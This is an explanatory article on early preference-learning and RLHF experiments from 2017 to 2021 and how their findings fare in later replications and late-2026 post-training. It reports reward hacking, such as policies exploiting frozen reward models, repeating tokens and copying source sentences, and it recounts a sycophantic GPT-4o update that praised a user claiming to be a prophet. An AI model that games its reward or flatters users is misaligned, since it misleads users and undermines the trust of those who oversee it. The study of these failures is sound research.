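# Which findings from early preference-learning experiments still hold for frontier models

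## How models are trained from human comparisons

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, such as summarization, where nobody can write down a formula for a good summary but most readers can pick the better of two. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed the modern form between 2017 and 2021, first on video games and simulated robots and then on language models. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention in 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF in training ChatGPT.

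Developers still use a few findings from the early experiments, and researchers still cite them in debates about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The experiments found that a small number of human judgments is enough for training, that training on judgments works better than imitating human-written examples, and that too much optimization makes outputs worse. The models in these experiments were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and training methods have changed a good deal since. Whether a finding still holds depends largely on which part of the training procedure produced it.

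### Collecting comparisons

The basic loop comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, then marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network called the policy chose the actions in the clips. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices, and the policy was trained to earn higher scores from the reward model.

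"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people in some domains found them easier to give than numerical scores, and they were just as useful for learning what people preferred. A comparison also requires only that the judge recognize good behavior. Most people can see which of two attempts by a simulated robot comes closer to a backflip, even if they couldn't steer the robot through one themselves.

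With language models, people compare texts instead of clips. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a woman he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach. Summary A, from a model trained on human feedback, includes the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for advice. Summary B, from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, includes the beach, the recent meeting and the request, but omits that this is his first date.

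A hired labeler reads the post and both summaries, then picks the one that would better serve a reader who could not see the post. This choice is called a comparison, and it is the basic unit of preference data. Stiennon and colleagues collected tens of thousands of comparisons, using summaries from the current policy, earlier models and the reference texts, which were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts.

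The timing of the labels also matters. Christiano and colleagues used online feedback, in which the policy acted, people compared its behavior, and the reward model was trained on their judgments, all in parallel. New labels therefore kept covering the policy's current behavior. Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches of comparisons and retrained their models between batches. This feedback is called frozen because the reward model stayed fixed during each training run. A frozen reward model may end up scoring outputs quite unlike the ones people judged.

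### From choices to scores

A policy produces far more outputs than people can compare, so a reward model scores each one. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by taking a language model they had already trained on summaries and adding a layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number, the reward r.

The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton note its long use in rating players and predicting wins in board games and sports. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

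P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler will choose A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

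The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, points out in the RLHF Book that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference texts averaged 0.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong for B. Over thousands of pairs, these corrections make the scores depend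 on whatever features of the texts best predict the labelers' choices.

The formula assumes that every output can be scored on a single scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than a third summary C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. It can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also can't distinguish noise from disagreement. A 73% preference for A could come from labelers who all waver, or from a majority who consistently prefer detail and a minority who consistently prefer brevity. Christiano and colleagues corrected for labeler error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the gap in reward.

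### Optimizing the policy

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. The reward model scores only complete summaries, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

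Their policy did not maximize the reward alone. For a post x and a summary y, the full objective was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write summary A, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and A's reward of 1.5 shrinks to 1.2.

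The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Its unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense (Kasy, 2027, *Foundations of machine learning*).

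The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, since maximizing reward alone could reduce them to one kind, and it keeps outputs close to the texts on which the reward model trained. The second purpose matters more for the debate over the old findings, because a weak penalty can amplify the reward model's errors. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the policy almost never produces B. That is fine if A is better, but if the one-point lead is a mistake, a modest error in the reward model makes the policy choose A over B almost every time.

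Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the policy improves on the measure, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) repeated because a quirk of the reward model favors them. Such behavior is also a case of reward hacking, the broader term for earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

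### Two simpler methods

A developer can skip the reward model and train the language model to imitate good examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to predict demonstrations or reference texts token by token. For the beach post, the target would be the poster's own summary, which describes a first date after three years in a relationship. A reader could easily think from this phrase that the relationship had ended, but the model would still train to reproduce it.

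Stiennon and colleagues objected to imitation because its training target includes weak examples along with strong ones and does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. A comparison applies to the whole text and also indicates what to avoid. In practice, RLHF normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the two methods work together. The dispute is about what comparisons add and what resources they require.

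Best-of-N still uses the reward model but skips reinforcement learning. The developer draws N outputs from an unchanged model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the model writes sixteen summaries of the beach post and the user sees one. This avoids the risk of a reinforcement learning run going wrong, but generating each answer takes sixteen times as much compute.

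Best-of-N also stays close to the original model. If no two outputs tie, its KL divergence from that model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. PPO typically moves much further from the original. That makes best-of-N convenient for experiments, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a reference text. Best-of-N can still overoptimize, since a larger N gives more chances to find an output that the reward model scores too highly.

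Developers can also train on the selected outputs, a technique called rejection sampling. Lambert describes it in *Rejection Sampling* as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Another shortcut, introduced in 2023, is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It uses no separate reward model but aims for the same penalized objective.

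### Post-training in late 2026

Developers now use "post-training" for all the training a language model gets after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF, once the main part of post-training, is now one of several.

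Model size is the most visible change. The largest policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained had 6.7 billion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model, released in July, with 2.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many, though only 104 billion are active at once. It is near the frontier, the group of most capable general models at a given date. Training datasets have also grown. According to the RLHF Book, the standard recipe of 2022 used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

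The source of the reward has changed more. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. The policy then has no learned model of human preferences to exploit, though it can still exploit an incomplete test. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use AI feedback, meaning comparisons or scores from a model instead of a person. These scores are often based on a rubric, a weighted checklist written for each task. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubric-based training as increasingly the default for tasks that no program can check.

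In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the policy produces eight answers to each prompt, and a second model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges every answer against every criterion in a rubric. The main criteria carry weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 according to severity, specified mistakes subtract from the total, and the reward cannot fall below zero. This calculation does not use a Bradley-Terry formula. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a general drawback of rubric rewards, which is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

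The tasks are also longer. Summaries in the 2020 experiments were shorter than 48 tokens. Kimi K3's developers trained it on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools and software, over contexts of up to a million tokens. A person can compare two short summaries quickly, but comparing two records of agentic work takes substantial effort.

Human comparisons are still used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. But human comparisons are now only one part of the training mix, so a finding about them applies only to that part, and developers seldom publish how large it is.

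### What it means for an old result to hold

The question of whether a finding from 2020 still holds can mean any of three things, and the answers can differ. One example of such a finding is the claim that too much optimization makes outputs worse.

The claim may hold in the sense that repeating the experiment gives the same result. Researchers would train models of the same size on the same Reddit posts, gradually weaken the penalty, and see quality rise and then fall as before. That would make luck, coding errors and undocumented choices less likely explanations for the original result, but it would not show whether the claim holds for a model 400 times larger.

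A finding may also survive a change of scale or method. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and graded it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same effect using human labelers instead of a held-out reward model. Finding it with a different measure supports generalizing more than an exact repeat would, but only across the conditions that the researchers varied.

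Overoptimization may also appear in deployed systems. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, to the point of praising a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert links such behavior to preference data that reward supportive answers too heavily relative to accurate ones. Cases like this matter most to users, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a product update changes many things at once and the public has no copy of the model trained less heavily on the same data for comparison. The episode shows that this kind of failure can reach users, but it cannot by itself establish that overoptimization was the cause.

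## What the 2017–2021 experiments did and claimed

The early experiments are easier to interpret than failures in deployed products because researchers could change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed. The first experiments also used video games and simulated robots, where researchers could use built-in scores to check whether a policy had learned its task.

### Robots and Atari games

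Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari games. The policies learned only from people's choices between clips. The researchers hid the true score from the policies and used it only for grading. They also removed less obvious hints, such as an episode ending when a robot falls over, because a policy can learn a good deal about a task from what ends an episode.

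Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Each comparison took three to five seconds. They made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work per task. Their labels covered less than 1% of the policy's behavior. On the robotics tasks, training on these labels worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the score. Results on the games were more mixed.

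To find out how much human error mattered, the team repeated the training with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. With 3,300 simulated labels, the policy matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders.

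Two games show that results depend heavily on what a judge can see in a clip of a second or two. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by trial and error. The human judges rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's score with the same algorithm.

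The method also worked on tasks that had no score. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Each task had only one run with human labels, compared with three or five with simulated labels, so a difference between human and simulated labels on any single task may be due to chance. An author, rather than a contractor, labeled two of the eight robotics tasks. The true reward in each robotics task was a quadratic formula that a network with two layers of 64 units could represent. This made the reward easy for a reward model to learn, which partly explains why 700 labels were enough.

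The claim that few labels suffice depended partly on prices. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one Atari run cost $25. Because the two costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues needed more labor and computing, with thousands of labeler hours for their training data and about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their largest policy.

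Comparisons alone produced no progress on two of the nine Atari games that Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. These were Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the three games in the set where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. A judge can only compare what the policy does, and an untrained policy that moves at random gives the judge nothing useful to choose between.

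Their remedy was to begin with demonstrations. The policy first imitated a few recorded games by an expert game tester, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a simulated judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, this combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. It also surpassed human play in Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation cannot do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester played rather badly. Most of the games went best with both demonstrations and comparisons.

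Ibarz and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. With a similar number of labels and no demonstrations, the score on Enduro rose from 0 to about 1,600 points, while the score on BeamRider fell from about 10,000 to 3,000. The number of labels a task needs therefore depends on the learning algorithm.

### Which clips to compare, and when

If labels are expensive, it seems sensible to collect them for the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

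Christiano and colleagues compared choosing pairs by how much their reward models disagreed with choosing pairs at random. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse. They called their measure of disagreement crude and said that a better method would estimate how useful each answer would be. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same measure, found no improvement over random choice and dropped it because it slowed training. These results are evidence against one simple way of choosing queries with small networks, but better ways were not tested.

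The timing of the labels made a much clearer difference. In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its volleys repeated the same sequence of shots forever. Early in training, a policy misses often and seldom wins a point, so a reward model trained on clips from that period can learn that missing is bad without learning what winning looks like.

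Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they froze the finished reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training with a reward model that was still learning, although a finished model should be better to train on. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it worked much worse. The new policies learned behavior that the reward model scored highly and the game did not, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed.

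With online feedback, such exploits did not last. Once a policy used an exploit often, the exploit appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down and the reward model changed. Performance still dipped at times, especially when the labels contained errors, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop protects effectively against reward hacking in Atari games.

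However, the evidence for that conclusion came mainly from the simulated judge, a program that reads the true score and so recognizes every exploit immediately. A person may not. The experiment shows that new labels repair a reward model when the labels are correct, but it provides little evidence about exploits that also fool the judge.

In the same study, human judges mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to help caused more trouble. In that game they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not punish death, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

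### From writing style to copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method from games to text. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers read a passage and four possible continuations, then picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another.

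These tasks needed little data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing. Training on 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference, as labelers still preferred the 5,000-comparison model 48% and 47% of the time. Frozen feedback did about as well as online feedback. A likely reason is that a language model already distinguishes cheerful text from gloomy text, so the labels only have to identify that distinction.

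Beating an untrained model is a weak test, though. In a separate experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as a simulated judge to measure how close a smaller model came to the best achievable result. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The published label counts also leave out answers to questions used to check labelers and work discarded because the labeler was poor. For a short training run, these excluded labels can outnumber the ones the model learns from.

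For summarization, the team collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and the other of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each figure below is the share of 1,024 texts for which at least two of three labelers chose the first option's summary over the second's.

| Contest | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model against supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
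| Feedback model against reference texts | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source against reference texts | 97% | 89% |
| Feedback model against first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| 60,000 comparisons against 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| Online feedback against frozen feedback | 64% | 65% |

Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Copying the first three sentences of the post did just as well against the human summaries, and labelers slightly preferred it to the trained model. The model had also learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Its main skill was skipping greetings and other preamble.

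The advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from the source is usually true. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the feedback model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so they partly explain the result.

Ziegler and colleagues did not think this explained everything, because it gave no reason for labelers to reject accurate summaries by people. They admitted to a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and the quality labelers judged. A labeler can quickly check whether a summary is copied, and one who does little else can get through many comparisons. Agreement rates fit the suspicion that labelers relied on this shortcut. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two authors agreed 61% of the time and two labelers 46%, but an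 author and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The labelers may have settled on a standard of their own, though the authors labeled only 100 questions, too few to be sure.

The last two rows of the table deserve less weight. On Reddit, the model with 60,000 comparisons did worse than the one with 30,000, which the extra data doesn't explain. Training runs vary considerably, and repeating them with human labelers was expensive, so the advantage of online feedback could also be partly noise.

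One accident showed how literally a policy follows its labels. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to get the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a run.

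### Managing the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, treated its failure as a problem with how labelers were supervised. Online collection had made bad labelers hard to catch, since their answers could enter the training data before anyone checked them. The team therefore switched to collecting labels in large batches and spent far more time with the labelers.

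New labelers went through paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. During the real task, they wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and got regular feedback, and the researchers dismissed those who performed worst. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between two summaries at random.

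The best evidence that this mattered comes from comparisons between fixed texts. The 2019 labelers almost always preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its reference summary, while the 2020 labelers rated this kind of simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. Since neither text came from a trained model, the change must come from the labelers, their instructions or the choice of posts. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the posts and dropped very short references, so better supervision doesn't explain all of the change.

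On news articles, by contrast, the well-trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences, giving them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54 for the references. The researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgments to find out whether this was another shortcut. In 20 of them, the labeler strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of those 20 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The labelers were right to prefer the copied sentences, because the references were poor summaries. These references were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

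### Judgments against imitation

Stiennon and colleagues used better labels and got the result that people quote most. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and trained models on this feedback. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did even better.

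Some of that gain came from length. The feedback models had learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the labelers' choices from which policy wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. The correction lowered the feedback models' scores by about 5 points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of the larger model's lead over supervised fine-tuning.

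The tenfold comparison is also less surprising given how the models were trained. A model that imitated the reference summaries perfectly would be preferred to them half the time, and making it larger mainly brings it closer to that rate. The feedback model was not limited in this way. The result shows that a better training target can be worth more than a larger model when the original target is weak, and here the original target was the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts.

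Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on good demonstrations. They acknowledged that a fair test would require labelers to spend the same amount of time writing high-quality summaries and a model fine-tuned on those, but they judged this too expensive. Their experiment compares carefully supervised judgments with unsupervised amateur writing, so it can't separate the effect of training on judgments from the effect of collecting data carefully. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compared judgments and demonstrations using equal labeler time, on summaries of books.

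In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared their models with a stronger human baseline. They trained versions of GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web in a text-only browser and quoting sources. Contractors used the same browser to write about 6,000 demonstration answers, following nearly the same criteria that labelers later used in about 21,500 comparisons.

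The best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations and then used best-of-N with N = 64. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The two comparisons used different judges and instructions, but the gap suggests how much a win over "human-written" text depends on who wrote the text and why.

Best-of-64 beat the imitation-only model 68% of the time, and reinforcement learning beat it 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues reported that tuning the imitation model's training length and sampling randomness closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning, so a hastily tuned baseline would have made feedback look better than it was. The comparisons also took more human effort than the demonstrations, roughly 3,600 hours against 1,500, at about 10 minutes per comparison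 and 15 per demonstration.

The labelers in this study were well trained and agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. They judged whether an answer's sources supported its claims, without doing research of their own. This made the work feasible, but it also meant that labelers who followed their instructions would reward a model for choosing convincing sources, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. The researchers saw early signs of this and expected it to get worse with more capable models.

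Training on comparisons may beat imitation only on some tasks. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested how often Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters could identify the better of several answers after each kind of training. Where answers range from poor to excellent, as with summaries, training on comparisons did much better, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about the same where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. Askell, Bai and colleagues expected similar gains in policies trained using these models, but they tested only how well the models recognized good answers.

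Askell and colleagues also found ways to use fewer labels. Before fine-tuning the larger models on 500 or 5,000 pairs, they trained them on public data that already contains preferences, such as votes on Stack Exchange and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. This made the models more accurate after fine-tuning on the same pairs. With very small datasets, a long prompt with examples of good conversations could work better than fine-tuning. The number of human comparisons a model needs therefore depends on what it has already learned.

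### Optimization and the accuracy of reward models

Stiennon and colleagues measured where overoptimization sets in by training a series of policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

The summaries improved at first, but as the policy moved further from the starting model, labelers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. By a KL divergence of 250 nats, the furthest point in the series, the reward model's predictions had become anti-correlated with people's choices. The policies in the main results stayed much closer to the starting model, at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

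The same pattern appeared with ROUGE, a cruder target that measures word overlap. When the researchers kept the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and much lower than with the learned reward models. Ziegler and colleagues had seen an extreme case in 2019, when they trained a model to write positive text without a KL penalty and it produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

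These tests are strong evidence that a peak exists, but weaker evidence of where it lies, because the reinforcement learning curve comes from one small, frozen reward model on one task. A better reward model should move the peak further out.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size by about 1.8. Across the full ranges tested, accuracy thus rose about 3 points with more data and about 11 with larger models. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

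The reward models' average accuracy hid some odd failures, and not all of them went away in the larger model. When a labeler improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher only 66% of the time, whereas other people chose it 76% of the time. When comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller reward model favored the single title in 85% of cases and the larger one in only 58%. Because reinforcement learning searches for such weaknesses, a reward model's accuracy on ordinary summaries can overstate how much optimization it will withstand before its scores become unreliable.

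Nakano and colleagues found the opposite pattern a year later. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy, while doubling the number of parameters added only about 0.4, although they described the trend with size as noisy. Their models were larger, from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, and size may help less once a model can already interpret the text it has to judge. The two OpenAI studies gave conflicting results on whether data or size matters more, so this finding was in doubt from the start.

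### Eight claims to test

People have drawn eight general claims from these experiments, most of them broader than the evidence behind them:

1. A few thousand human comparisons are enough to teach a policy what people want.
2. Choosing which outputs to compare by the disagreement among reward models helps little.
3. Policies learn to exploit a frozen reward model, and fresh labels prevent this.
4. Past some point, more optimization against a reward model lowers true quality.
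5. Models trained on human judgments produce better outputs than human-written reference texts.
6. Human feedback can outweigh a tenfold difference in model size.
7. Reward models improve slowly with more data and faster with more parameters.
8. Labelers reward shortcuts unless researchers manage them closely.

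## Attempts to repeat the original experiments

OpenAI released the Reddit posts, the human comparisons of summaries and a trained model from its 2020 summarization study, and most attempts to repeat the early experiments start from this material.

### Rebuilding the Reddit summarizer

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, wrote the whole training procedure from scratch and ran it on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on OpenAI's human comparisons, ran PPO on a million summaries, and used four random seeds for everything. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, while Huang and colleagues used a single one throughout, so their results depend less on tuning.

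The replication found the same trends with model size. Larger reward models predicted people's choices better, with accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% on held-out comparisons, and accuracy barely varied between random seeds. Each doubling in size added about 2.2 points, close to the 1.8 points in the 2020 study. Accuracy was nearly the same on summaries of news articles, which the reward models had never trained on. Larger policies also beat the reference summaries more often, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of the time.

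The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, so the rebuilt version was not a weak copy. The comparison doesn't show that the new code is better, because both policies are larger than OpenAI's model and started from different base models.

However, GPT-3.5, not a person, compared the new summaries with the reference texts. The reward models were trained on human comparisons from 2020, but whether people prefer the new summaries remains untested. The smallest reward model matched the human labels 63% of the time but matched GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 and the labelers evidently applied different standards to at least some summaries, so the 80% can't be compared with the win rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured with people.

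Summary length confounds the win rates, as it did in 2020. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the imitation-only models, and their win rate rose with length. They still beat the imitation-only models at every length, so length explains only part of their lead.

Two of the four smallest policies failed. They ended about 50 and 85 nats from their starting point, whereas OpenAI's main policies had stopped at 14 to 18. GPT-3.5 preferred the failed policies' summaries to the reference texts less than 20% of the time, and the summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Both runs still improved on the training objective, which is reward minus a KL penalty. At the strength used, the penalty for 85 nats was 4.25 points, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than that.

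This accident is good evidence that too much optimization lowers quality, because it recurred in new code and on different models without anyone trying to produce it. It also shows that relying on a single run is risky, since a team that trained one small policy could have concluded, depending on the seed, that RLHF works well or that it destroys the model.

### Three details that change the result

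Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, many of which they recovered by reading OpenAI's code. Three of them show how a choice unrelated to human preferences can determine an experiment's result.

A language model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token. Training also needs a padding token to bring all the texts in a batch to the same length, and the code ignores padding when it computes the loss. Programmers commonly use the end-of-text token as padding. The code then ignores the real endings too, so the model never learns to stop. Its summaries run too long, which can distort any comparison in which the judge favors longer text.

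The token at which the code reads the reward also matters. A reward model produces a score at every token, but training corrects only the score at the end-of-text token. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter model, the score was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, and only the last of these reflects what the model learned from comparisons. A summary that hits the length limit before it ends has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave every such summary a fixed −1. They suspected that OpenAI had done the same, since OpenAI's released model always ended its summaries within the limit.

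Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, usually to prevent overfitting. PPO computes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Before the first update these are the same network, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, however, two passes through the same network give different probabilities. If a token gets a probability of 0.30 in the first pass and 0.24 in the second, the ratio is 0.8 even though the policy hasn't changed. The KL penalty depends on the same probabilities, so it becomes noisy too. Turning dropout off fixes both problems.

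Such details make failures hard to interpret. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) tried to apply the method to a new language and subject. In the first PPO runs, the policy learned to write empty lines, random characters and broken word endings, which the reward model scored highly. Rescaling the rewards stopped this, but the policy then learned slowly and ended no better than it began. A policy trained with DPO on the same comparisons did improve, so the comparisons held usable information and the fault probably lay in the reward model or the reinforcement learning. With PPO alone, the result would have looked like evidence against learning from preferences.

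### Repeating the games and the style tasks

The game experiments were just as hard to reproduce. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes reproducing the experiment by Christiano and colleagues as a side project. Rahtz planned to spend three months on it but needed eight, and spent about $850 on cloud computing.

For a couple of months, training failed because Rahtz had put the pixel data on a standard scale for the policy but had forgotten to do so for the reward model. The reward model predicted choices accurately the whole time, so Rahtz had no sign of the mistake. Rahtz later fixed an error in how the reward model applied dropout, and training stopped working completely, again with no visible change in accuracy. On the simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in one run out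 of three.

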